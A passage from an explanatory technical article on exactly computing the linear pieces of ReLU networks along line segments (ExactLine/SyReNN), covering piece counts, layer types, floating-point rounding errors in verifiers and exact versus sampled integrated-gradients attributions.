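So the expected number of switches depends on the total distance z travels up and down, and extra turns raise it only if they add to that distance. Suppose z moves between 0.400 and 0.401 a total of 1,000 times, alternately up and down, and b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that b lies in this band, in which case the neuron switches 1,000 times. Otherwise it never switches. On average it switches once, the same as if z had risen once from 0 to 1. Earlier layers can give z many kinks without making it travel further.

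In the tent map, z travels further with every copy because the slope doubles each time. By the tenth copy it goes from 0 to 1 and back 256 times, while the threshold stays fixed at 1/2. The network in Bournez and colleagues' hardness proof also has steep slopes, which grow exponentially with the size of the 3-SAT problem.

### What the theorem assumes

The formula requires that the random weights have a joint probability density, and that the biases also have one once all the other parameters are known. This excludes networks in which a bias has a positive probability of taking some exact value, such as zero.

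Getting from the formula to "proportional to the number of neurons" takes more. The slopes must be bounded on average, and no bias may be too concentrated around one value. For standard random ReLU weights, Hanin and Rolnick bound the average slope by

C · exp(C · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … )),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. With three layers of 64 neurons, the sum in the inner brackets is about 0.05. With ten layers of two neurons it is 5, and it keeps growing as layers are added. The guarantee is therefore good for networks that are wide compared with their depth and becomes weak for very deep, narrow ones, which is also where the tent map and the hardness proof belong.

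The theorem is also about averages, so it does not bound how much the count varies from one network to another, and it assumes the line is chosen without looking at the weights. It does not imply that noise makes verification easy in general. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves a hardness result for randomly perturbed networks, although the number of inputs in that result grows with the problem size.

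A bigger gap is that the theorem does not limit how training changes the slopes and biases. The formula remains valid if the trained weights still have a density, which Hanin and Rolnick consider reasonable to expect, but training could make the slopes much steeper or push the biases towards particular values. They say their theory suggests but does not prove that the number of pieces is small after training.

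### Counts in trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick tested this on fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images. In each of six training runs, they computed the exact pieces along 100 lines, each passing through the all-zero image and a random training image. They did this layer by layer, much as ExactLine does.

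Before training, a line had about one piece per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but it stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the training data. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 192 neurons, so a line would have a few hundred pieces at most, far fewer than the worst-case bound of 65³, or about 275,000.

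The count before training is less surprising given that these lines were infinite. Practically every first-layer neuron switches exactly once on an infinite line, whatever its weights. The more informative results are that later layers did not multiply the count and that training changed it so little, but the experiment covers only small networks and an easy task.

Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the pieces of lines running from an all-black image to test images from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, for three larger, trained convolutional networks. In their later tool paper, they also report how long their program SyReNN took to analyse 100 lines in each network.

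| Network | Average pieces per line | Seconds for 100 lines | Seconds per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 20.8 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 183.3 | 1.8 |
| Large | 14,065 | 615.5 | 6.2 |

The averages exclude some images for which a sampling method needed more than 1,000 samples, and the lines for those images may well have had more pieces. Even so, 14,065 pieces is far below the worst case. Sotoudeh and Thakur mention networks of more than 60,000 neurons. If the large network is one of them, it had fewer than one piece for every four neurons.

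Counts from different papers are not always comparable. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six commonly used definitions of a linear region, which can give different totals for the same network. On a line, the main question is whether to count redundant breakpoints. Counting them gives the two-layer loan network four pieces instead of three. With random weights, exact cancellation has probability zero, so redundant breakpoints almost always occur because other neurons block the signal from the neuron that switches.

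### Why most neurons never switch

Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute their low counts to most neurons being stable, meaning they stay on or stay off along the whole segment. A first-layer neuron's input changes between Q and R by at most the length of its weight vector times the length of the segment. If the neuron receives 5 at Q, its weight vector has length 1 and the segment has length 3, it receives at least 2 at R and can't switch in between. In later layers, the slope of a neuron's input changes from piece to piece, but the same argument holds as long as the slopes stay moderate.

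Even so, breakpoints can be close to an input. For 10,000 random inputs to their MNIST networks, Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance to the nearest point, in any direction, where the network switches from one affine function to another. With N neurons, the average distance was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, or 0.002 to 0.008 for 192 neurons. A small change in the right direction is therefore nearly always enough to switch some neuron, though the great majority are not close to switching. Since the expected number of breakpoints is proportional to length, a short segment between an image and a slightly altered copy should have far fewer pieces than the long one from a black image to a photograph. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes also tend to have fewer pieces on comparable lines.

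The number of stable neurons also gives a rough check on the CIFAR10 figures. Every neuron that switches creates a breakpoint, and two neurons rarely switch at the same place. In a network of 60,000 neurons with 14,065 pieces, at most about 14,000 neurons switch, so at least three quarters must be stable.

### Running time and memory

The times in the table come from a desktop processor with 32 GB of memory, and SyReNN used no graphics card. The number of pieces grew about fivefold from the small network to the large one, and the time grew about thirtyfold. Larger networks take longer because there are more breakpoints and each one has to go through bigger layers.

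The most computationally demanding cases that Sotoudeh and Thakur report are very large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train large image classifiers. ExactLine took over an hour on these, mostly because of their huge max pooling layers. Finding where the largest entry in a pooling window changes takes time proportional to the square of the window size. Storing the network's internal values at thousands of breakpoints often took hundreds of gigabytes, so the program splits the segment into shorter parts when memory runs low and analyses them separately.

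## For which networks is the answer exact, and how exact?

ExactLine is exact for any network whose layers turn each line segment into a finite number of line segments. That includes ReLU image classifiers and the ACAS Xu networks, but not the transformers behind current language models. The proofs assume perfect arithmetic, so answers computed in practice can still contain rounding errors.

### Layers that keep the pieces straight

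| Layer | New breakpoints on a straight piece |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolution | None |
| Batch normalisation after training | None |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | At most one per neuron |
| Hard tanh | At most two per neuron |
| MaxPool | At most s − 1 per window of s numbers |
| Concatenation, residual sum | None beyond those of the two branches |

Batch normalisation qualifies only after training. During training, it rescales each number using the average and spread of the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch.

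The last row concerns networks that split into branches. Concatenation puts the outputs of two branches end to end, and a residual sum adds the input of a group of layers back to its output. The branches may bend at different points, but when the bend points of both are combined in order, both branches are affine between each point and the next, and so are their concatenation and sum. In x + ReLU(−2x), which equals |x|, the first term is straight and the second bends at zero, so the sum also bends at zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur include a concatenation layer in their software. A residual sum needs only an additional affine layer that adds the matching entries.

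According to a 2021 paper, nearly all the leading image classifiers bundled with PyTorch, a popular deep learning library, were piecewise-linear. Many newer image classifiers are not, because they use smooth activations or attention.

### Layers that bend the pieces into curves

The slope of tanh changes everywhere, so if a tanh neuron's input varies along a segment, its output is a curve that no finite list of straight pieces can reproduce exactly. GELU, a common activation function in language models, looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner and has the same problem.

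Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers entering the layer and divides by their standard deviation. This divisor changes along the line, whereas batch normalisation divides by a fixed number. Suppose three numbers entering the layer move in a straight line from (1, −1, 0) to (2, 0, −2). Their mean is zero throughout. The first output is 1.22 at both ends but 1.39 halfway along, so it is not linear between them.

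Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token (a word or part of a word, represented by a list of numbers) use information from the others. The network computes a query for one token and a key for each token it can attend to, and multiplies the query by each key to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is a weighted average of other numbers computed from the tokens. If both tokens vary along the line, the score is quadratic in α. For example, if a query and a key are each a single number that runs from −1 to 1, their product falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1.

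*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the difficulty of verifying attention to this product, not to softmax. Bounding the output of a single attention head over boxes of inputs is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query varies. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time. On a line, a quadratic in the single variable α is easy to solve, so this source of hardness matters much less. The pieces are still curved, though, and replacing softmax with a piecewise-linear function would not make them linear.

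### A softmax at the end of a classifier

Classifiers usually end with a softmax too, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang note. It converts the scores sᵢ into probabilities

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. A verifier can therefore find every change of label from the scores alone.

Questions about the probabilities themselves are harder. On the earlier piece, where the three scores run from (3, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 3), the second class has a probability of 0.26 at both ends but 0.45 halfway along, although its score never changes. Someone who checked only the ends would wrongly conclude that the probability stays below 0.4.

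Lower bounds are still easy to check. The logarithm of pᵢ is sᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). On a piece, the first term is affine and the second is convex before it is subtracted, so the difference is concave and has its minimum at one of the ends. If a class has a probability of at least 0.25 at both ends, it has at least that everywhere between them. For an upper bound, a verifier has to find the peak, usually by numerical search. With two classes, both kinds of bound are linear conditions on the scores, so a probability above 0.9 means a score difference above ln 9, or about 2.2.

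Similarly, one gradient per piece is enough to compute integrated gradients exactly for a class's score in a ReLU network. It isn't enough for the class's probability, because the probability's gradient changes within a piece.

### Approximating smooth networks and transformers

For functions such as tanh, Sotoudeh and Thakur planned to use straight-line over-approximations, but left this to future work. The number of pieces required for one neuron would be modest. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) uses a standard bound for replacing a smooth function u by a straight line across an interval of width h:

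error ≤ h² · sup|u″| / 8.

The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in size, so intervals of width 0.1 keep the error below 0.001. Sixty such intervals cover inputs from −3 to 3.

If 100 tanh neurons each have an error of up to 0.001, their joint output lies somewhere in a thin 100-dimensional tube. A method that follows a line can't carry this tube through the next layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur raise the same objection to adding error bounds to their algorithm for planes, because even a very flat region would gain dimensions.

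Recent transformer verifiers still incur some of this loss. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) takes an interval for each of K scores and finds the exact minimum of any weighted sum of the softmax outputs by checking only K + 1 candidates. The result is exact only if the scores vary independently within their intervals. In the three-class example, the intervals allow the first and third scores to be zero at the same time, which would give the second class a probability of 0.79. These two scores are never both zero on the line, where the second class's true maximum probability is 0.45.

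Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, track how attention scores vary together. They describe a set of inputs by polynomials in shared variables, and a segment would need only one variable. Products of queries and keys stay exact, while softmax, layer normalisation and GELU need over-approximations. To find which token receives the most attention, they compare the scores directly, without applying the softmax. For a segment entering a first attention layer with no normalisation before it, the difference between two scores would be a quadratic in α, so one could find every change of the most-attended token exactly. Their own experiments use boxes around an input and sets spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence.

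For deeper layers, the method estimates the approximation error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Tests on 450 cases found no counterexample, which is encouraging but weaker than a proof. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample. A search for violations found none in 90.9% of cases, so the true rate could be much higher.

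Ataei's method has a proven error bound, which shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, but it covers one attention head at a time. None of these methods produces an exact list of pieces for a whole transformer. ExactLine therefore does not apply to current large language models, vision transformers, or convolutional networks with GELU or similar activations. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so even approximate verification is far from handling the largest models.

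### Exact arithmetic and floating point

Most programs for neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round the result of each operation. In single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits, 1/3 becomes roughly 0.33333334. In the loan example, this rounding moves the first breakpoint by about three seconds of the applicant's age.

Rounding can cause much larger errors in other ways of describing a region. A program can store a polytope as a list of corners or as a list of inequalities, each of which describes everything on one side of a flat boundary. A small error in an inequality tilts the boundary, and the error grows with distance. If the boundary y = 0 becomes y = 0.000001x, it is off by 0.001 at x = 1,000. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that such errors can quickly compound over the layers of a network until the description is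 unusable. ExactLine stores each piece by its two ends, which are its corners, and a rounding error in a corner only moves that corner slightly.

A breakpoint can still move noticeably if a neuron's input barely changes along the segment. An error of δ in neuron i's input shifts its breakpoint by about δ/|Rᵢ − Qᵢ|. For example, if the input runs from −0.000001 to 0.000001 and is off by 0.0000001, the breakpoint moves by a twentieth of the segment. The neuron's output is close to zero there, so the effect on the final scores is usually small. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that errors were small in practice and unlikely to cause meaningful problems, but they don't give a bound.

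They later suggested two remedies. One is to replace floating-point numbers with rational numbers, stored as exact fractions. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, and ExactLine needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparisons, so no rounding is necessary. But the numerators and denominators grow longer from layer to layer, which slows the computation. This remedy would not work for tanh, because the tanh of a nonzero fraction is never a fraction.

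The other remedy is to find the breakpoints quickly in floating point and then check them with more digits. At α = 0.33333334, for example, this check would show that the approval neuron is already slightly on, and could correct the breakpoint. A few verifiers for full-dimensional regions instead round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, which is safe but would create the thin tube again on a line.

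### Wrong verdicts caused by rounding

Rounding has made complete verifiers give wrong answers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, which checks robustness with an optimisation solver. They darkened each image, moving it along a straight line towards black, until MIPVerify only just certified it as robust. They then made tiny random changes to the most vulnerable image the verifier could find nearby. They tested 64 original images with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out in 82 of the 320 cases. These cases were deliberately borderline, so the result does not estimate how often ordinary certificates are wrong.

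They also changed a single pixel by less than a millionth and saw the scores fluctuate irregularly, although no neuron switched. A network that is affine on a piece in theory is therefore not exactly affine when a computer runs it. Using rational arithmetic in the verifier can't fix this, because the deployed network still rounds.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tests a certifier that already uses exact fractions. For three ordinary image classifiers, he found pairs of inputs that the certifier wrongly guaranteed would get the same label, but the inputs in each pair were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 apart. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image.

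Murray then altered the networks' weights. In the MNIST network, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these certified images, he found a nearby image with a different label. A similar change to a CIFAR10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* also uses rounding to construct networks that mislead a verifier.

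The same gap between theory and execution exists on a line, although neither Jia and Rinard nor Murray tested ExactLine. It matters most when the margin is tiny or the network comes from an untrusted source. Murray bounds the total rounding error and requires the margin to exceed that bound as well. On a line, a verifier could apply this test at each breakpoint, provided the bound holds along the whole segment. Checking the program code would be more direct, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

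### Memory and large images

VGG-16, a well-known ImageNet classifier, helps explain the hour-long runs and hundreds of gigabytes that Sotoudeh and Thakur reported for ImageNet. Its first convolutional layer outputs 224 × 224 × 64 numbers, or about 3.2 million, which take up 13 megabytes in single precision. ExactLine needs these values at every breakpoint, so 10,000 breakpoints would require about 128 gigabytes.

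The answer remains exact when the program splits the segment to save memory, because each part is also a segment and the program can join the lists of breakpoints afterwards. Each join adds at most one redundant breakpoint. The 2021 version of the software monitors its memory use and pauses work on parts of the line until more memory is available. Merging pieces into an over-approximation also saves memory, but the answer is then no longer exact.

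Splitting does not reduce the total work, because the program has to check every MaxPool window on every piece. The first MaxPool layer in VGG-16 has about 800,000 windows, so 10,000 pieces require about 8 billion checks in that layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur ran their 2019 experiments only on ordinary processors and suggested using graphics processors (GPUs) for larger networks. In 2021 they still listed GPU support as future work, so they have no GPU times to compare with the hour-long runs. A GPU should speed up the MaxPool checks because it can process many windows at once. But most graphics cards don't have the hundreds of gigabytes of memory needed, so the program would still have to split the segment.

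## What does sampling points on the same line miss?

Researchers usually study a network's behavior along a line by running it at a few dozen or a few hundred points and assuming that nothing unusual happens in between. This takes little memory and works for any network, including the transformers that ExactLine can't handle. But the outputs at those points don't by themselves limit what the network does between them.

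### Gaps between the samples

Sampling n evenly spaced points, including both ends of the line, leaves gaps of length 1/(n − 1) and misses any behaviour confined to a gap. In the two-layer loan network, the rule against borderline ratings fails between α = 1/2 and α = 11/18, which is a ninth of the line. Samples at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 give ratings of 0, 0, 2 and 3, all of which satisfy the rule. Eleven samples would leave gaps of a tenth, so at least one would land in any stretch a ninth of the line long. But we would need to know the length of the failing stretch in advance to know that eleven samples were enough.

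Ten composed copies of the tent map are a more extreme case. Their output is zero at every multiple of 1/512, so a plot of 513 evenly spaced samples would be a flat line at zero. Between each sample and the next, the output rises to 1 and falls back to zero.

Random samples avoid this kind of coincidence, but they only support a statement about how much of the line could be bad. If a property fails on a fraction p of the line, the probability that n independent random points all miss the failure is

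(1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. After 299 samples without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the property fails on less than 1% of the line. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 samples, and no number of samples lowers it to zero. Sampling gives the same kind of statement about image generators. Whether such a bound is good enough depends on the question. On a line that covers 60,000 feet of distance between two aircraft, a 1% bound still allows failures over almost 600 feet.

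### What else we would need to know

A limit on how fast the output can change turns samples into proof. Suppose a classifier's margin changes by at most L per unit of α, and two neighbouring samples a distance h apart have margins m₁ and m₂. At a distance s from the left sample, the margin is at least m₁ − Ls. Working from the right sample, it is at least m₂ − L(h − s). The two bounds are equal at the worst possible point, where they give

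margin ≥ (m₁ + m₂ − Lh)/2.

The label therefore can't change between the samples if m₁ + m₂ is greater than Lh. With margins of 0.5 and 0.7 and L = 20, any spacing below 0.06 rules out a change. For the ten tent maps, L is 1,024. The same reasoning applied to two zeros 1/512 apart shows only that the output between them is at most 1, which correctly allows for the peaks.

A good L is hard to find. Multiplying the most each layer can stretch its input gives a valid limit, but few inputs get the maximum stretch in every layer, so this limit is often far too large. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to L.

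Checking each neuron's state at the samples helps more. If every neuron is in the same state at two samples, both lie in the same convex cell, so the network is affine on the whole stretch between them. Otherwise, at least one neuron switches between them, and we can divide the stretch and repeat the check.

Slopes can locate a breakpoint more directly. At α = 0.4 the loan network's rating is 0 with a slope of 0, and at α = 0.6 it is 1.4 with a slope of 9. Extended backwards, the second line, 1.4 + 9(α − 0.6), reaches zero at α = 4/9, which is the exact breakpoint. This works only if there is a single breakpoint between the two samples. If there are several, the lines can meet where there is no breakpoint. Equal slopes at the two samples don't rule out breakpoints between them.

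### Searching with queries alone

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) try to reconstruct an unknown network from its outputs, without seeing its weights, neurons or gradients. They search for breakpoints because these show where the network's neurons switch on or off.

Their search starts with the two ends of a segment and its midpoint. For every three consecutive points, it compares the average slope between the first two with the average slope between the last two. If the slopes match, apart from computation error, it removes the middle point. If they differ, it adds a new point on each side of the middle point, a third of the way to the neighbouring point. Repeating this narrows down where the breakpoints are.

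For the loan rating, the search starts with the points 0, 1/2 and 1, where the ratings are 0, 0.5 and 3. The slopes between these points are 1 and 5, so the search adds points at 1/3 and 2/3 and continues.

For two copies of the tent map, however, the output is zero at all three starting points. The slopes between them are both zero, so the search removes the midpoint and stops without finding any of the three breakpoints. Starting with more points would fix this example, but the search would still fail on a network with finer teeth.

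An occasional missed breakpoint does little harm to Rolnick and Körding's method, because they search many random segments and need only one point on each first-layer neuron's boundary to get started. They also place the segments far from the origin, where the boundaries are further apart. In their experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. A miss matters more in verification, where a single missed breakpoint can mean missing the only counterexample on a line.

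### The aircraft that turned the wrong way

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared exact and sampled plots for an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network trained by Kyle Julian and colleagues. In one scenario, an intruder approaches head-on and only its distance varies. The sampled plot shows an unbroken stretch of "weak left" along part of this line. The exact plot shows a stretch of "strong left" inside it that every sample missed.

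They then drew many such lines on one map, some varying the distance and others the angle. The map has a sizeable region behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can cause a weak left turn, towards the intruder. It also has several patches of strong turns surrounded by weak ones. A sampled map of the same network shows little of this behaviour. It looks mostly symmetric, and the aircraft usually turns away from a nearby intruder.

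The result depends on the chosen sampling density, and a dense enough sample would have found the same stretches. Sotoudeh and Thakur claim only that nobody knows beforehand what density is enough. Their own map is exact on each line but contains no information about the space between lines, which needs a two-dimensional analysis.

A patch of odd advice is a definite, fixable fault, though it may not lead to a collision, since the network gives new advice as the aircraft move. In their later tool paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur adjusted the network's weights to remove the pockets of strong turns and the bands of weak-left advice behind the aircraft.

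### An attribution as an exact sum

The aircraft study shows that samples can miss something, but not how large the error usually is. We can measure that error with integrated gradients, because they produce a set of numbers and we can compare the sampled numbers with the exact ones.

Pixel i's attribution is its change from the baseline x′ to the input x, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, times the average of gᵢ(α) along the path, where gᵢ(α) is the sensitivity of the output F to that pixel. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives this property from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)gᵢ(α), so integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F.

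In a ReLU network, gᵢ is constant on each piece found by ExactLine, because no neuron switches there. With k ReLU layers, the output on a piece is

F(x) = wDₖWₖ … D₁W₁x + c,

where the W's are the weight matrices, the D's are the diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that stand for the ReLU layers, w contains the weights of the chosen output and c collects all the constants. The gradient is the product wDₖWₖ … D₁W₁, which stays the same as long as the D's do. It also holds slightly to either side of the line, as the sensitivity to a single pixel requires, because a neuron that is clearly on or off doesn't switch when the input moves a tiny distance.

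The integral therefore becomes a sum over the pieces. If piece r runs from Pᵣ to Pᵣ₊₁,

IGᵢ = Σᵣ (Pᵣ₊₁,ᵢ − Pᵣ,ᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ at any point inside piece r).

Sotoudeh and Thakur use the midpoint of each piece, though any interior point would do.

*Manually calculating integrated gradient*, a thread on the forum of the PyTorch library, contains a small example that we can check by hand:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),

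with the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the path, the outer ReLU receives 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, so it switches on at α = 1/2. The gradient is (0, 0) in the first half and (1, −1) in the second. The attributions are therefore 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5, which add up to F(3, 1) = 1. Two gradients give the exact answer.

The proof needs each neuron to be clearly on or off inside a piece. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a case where this fails, max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the gradient is undefined at every point of the path, so the attributions don't exist. Software will still return values, but they depend on how the function is written. If we treat the slope of ReLU at zero as 0, writing the function as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives all the credit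 to x₁.

### How far off the samples were

Before ExactLine, people approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. The standard version, a left sum, used the point at the start of each of m equal intervals. In the forum example, a left sum with m = 5 uses the points 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Only two of the five lie in the second half, so the attributions are 1.2 and −0.4 instead of 1.5 and −0.5.

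Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in 2017, recommended using enough samples that the attributions add up to approximately F(x) − F(x′). In practice this had meant 20 to 1,000 samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed this advice on the three CIFAR10 networks whose pieces they had counted, again with an all-black baseline, and compared the results with the exact attributions. They then increased the number of samples until the error fell to 5%.

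| Network | Average error with the recommended check | Left-sum samples for 5% error | Trapezoidal samples for 5% error | Gradients for the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45.34% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The errors in the first column are large enough to change which pixels look important. They probably arose because the check often stopped too early, since a few hundred samples were usually enough to bring the error down to 5%.

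The other columns are more favorable to sampling. On the large network, 223 samples came within 5% of the exact answer, which takes 14,065 gradients to compute, or 63 times as many. The ratios for the small and medium networks are about 28 and 39. Sampling can estimate an average of thousands of gradients accurately without including all of them, especially if many pieces are short or have similar gradients.

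The average sample counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so some images will need many more than the table suggests. Sotoudeh and Thakur also required the error to stay within 5% with up to five additional samples, because in some cases five samples gave an accurate answer by chance, while four or six gave a very poor one.

They recommend computing exact attributions where this takes only a few seconds. Otherwise, one can compute exact attributions for a set of test images, find how many samples those images need, and use that number from then on. Calibrating with 100 images on the large network would take about 1.4 million gradients, but only once. The number is a prediction of how many samples similar images need, so someone who needs accuracy to within 5% on nearly every image should choose a number that was enough for nearly every test image, not just the average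 one.

### Why the totals can be right and the pixels wrong

The recommended check tests only the sum of the attributions. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that for a smooth network, the gap between this sum and F(x) − F(x′) equals the sampling error in the integral of the pixels' summed contributions. If one pixel's attribution is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, the gap is zero.

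The check can pass even when every attribution is wrong. In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), the exact attributions are 1 and −1, but a left sum with one sample gives 0 and 0. These pass the check because they sum to 0 and the output is zero at both ends of the line. A CIFAR10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so errors can cancel in many ways.

Accurate attributions must have a small gap, so the check can catch some bad approximations, but it can't show that an approximation is good. Doubling the number of samples and seeing whether each pixel's attribution changes is a somewhat better test, though it can also miss a narrow piece with a very different gradient.

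### Left sums and the trapezoidal rule

The trapezoidal rule uses the average of the gradients at the two ends of each interval. This is the same as averaging the left and right sums, and it needs only one more gradient than either.

We can see why it helps by looking at one interval of width h in which a pixel's sensitivity jumps by J at a fraction u of the way across. The left sum misses the jump, so its error is J(1 − u)h, which is at most Jh. The trapezoidal rule counts the jump over half the interval, so its error is J|u − 1/2|h, which is at most Jh/2. If the jump is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the average error also halves, from Jh/2 to Jh/4.

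The trapezoidal rule can still have a larger error than the left sum, as it does when the jump falls in the last quarter of the interval. On all three networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur found images for which the trapezoidal rule was less accurate than the left and right sums. On average, though, it needed 20–40% fewer samples per image. Right sums did not improve on left sums, needing 139, 148 and 278 samples on the three networks.

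In the forum example, the trapezoidal rule with six points gives exactly 1.5 and −0.5, but only because the breakpoint at 0.5 happens to lie halfway between the samples at 0.4 and 0.6.

### Scores or probabilities?

Sotoudeh and Thakur define F as a function whose values lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that it outputs a probability. But their proof covers only networks whose sole nonlinearity is ReLU, which rules out a softmax. They don't say which output they used in the experiments. It was more likely the class score before the softmax, because their sum is exact for that score. If they used probabilities, their "exact" attributions were approximations, although with thousands of pieces they could still be good ones.

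The definition may follow convention. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) also defines F with values between 0 and 1, then applies the method to parts of a class score, which is not limited to that range.

Exact breakpoints are useful for probabilities too. With two classes, the probability p depends only on the difference d between the two scores. If d goes from d₀ to d₁ on a piece and p goes from p₀ to p₁, the average sensitivity of p to d on that piece is

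(p₁ − p₀)/(d₁ − d₀).

Multiplying the piece's attributions for d by this number gives its exact attributions for p. With more classes, we need the gradient of each class's score on every piece, and we have to integrate the softmax numerically. The integration takes no further runs of the network because the scores are known everywhere on the piece.

### What the software does now

In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur reported that the official implementation of integrated gradients had switched to the trapezoidal rule because of their results. Xplique, an explanation library, also uses the trapezoidal rule, which its documentation page *Integrated Gradients* describes as more accurate than a left sum. *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020), an official example for the Keras library, uses it as well. But SecML, a library for machine-learning security, uses a right sum with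 50 steps.

Captum's *Integrated Gradients* lists the trapezoidal rule as an option in Captum, the main PyTorch library for attributions. The default is Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 steps, which Seldon also uses in an example for its own library. This method spaces the samples unevenly and gives them different weights, chosen so that n samples integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1 exactly.

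Captum describes this as the fastest of its methods to converge. That is true for smooth functions, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every breakpoint, which removes most of the advantage. It gives exactly 1.5 and −0.5 in the forum example only because the breakpoint is in the middle of the line and the samples are symmetric about it. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test this method, but the trapezoidal rule needed more than fifty steps on average for each of their three networks, so the default of fifty steps may not be accurate to 5%.

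The library can also return an approximation error, which is 0.0057 in the guide's example. This is the error in the sum of the attributions, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are right.

### Attributions in recent research

Recent papers still sample points along the line. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, call the integral intractable to compute directly and use a Riemann sum. Their claim is too strong for small ReLU networks but reasonable for the large ImageNet classifiers they study, where ExactLine can take over an hour for one line. Hoarau and colleagues use evenly spaced samples from a black baseline and recommend 50 to 300 of them.

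An exact sum removes the numerical error from these attributions, but they still depend on the choice of baseline. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline any black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the network uses it. Zhuo and Ge show a photograph of a Doberman in which the black parts of the dog get zero attribution for this reason. They list several alternative baselines and paths, and note that there is no consensus on the best baseline.

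In language models, the line usually runs between two sets of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. These models aren't piecewise-linear, so there is no exact sum to calibrate against. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tests nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 and measures the gap in the total for each. The gap levels off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but Qwen converges more slowly, so the paper uses 1,000 steps for it.

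*XU-RS* (2026) varies the number of samples from line to line. It compares each prompt with 128 references, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, instead of the 262,144 needed if every reference had 2,048 points. According to the paper, nobody ran the larger calculation, so its accuracy is unknown. Uneven sampling is sensible, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggested using exact breakpoints to design such schemes, but that would require a network that has breakpoints.

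Another option is to change the network so that a few samples are enough. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* uses a polynomial architecture to do this for graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and connections. Along a line, the gradient of a polynomial network is a polynomial in α, so there are no breakpoints to find. If that polynomial has degree at most 9, for example, five Gauss–Legendre samples give the integral exactly, apart from rounding.

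## How does this differ from propagating a full-dimensional region?

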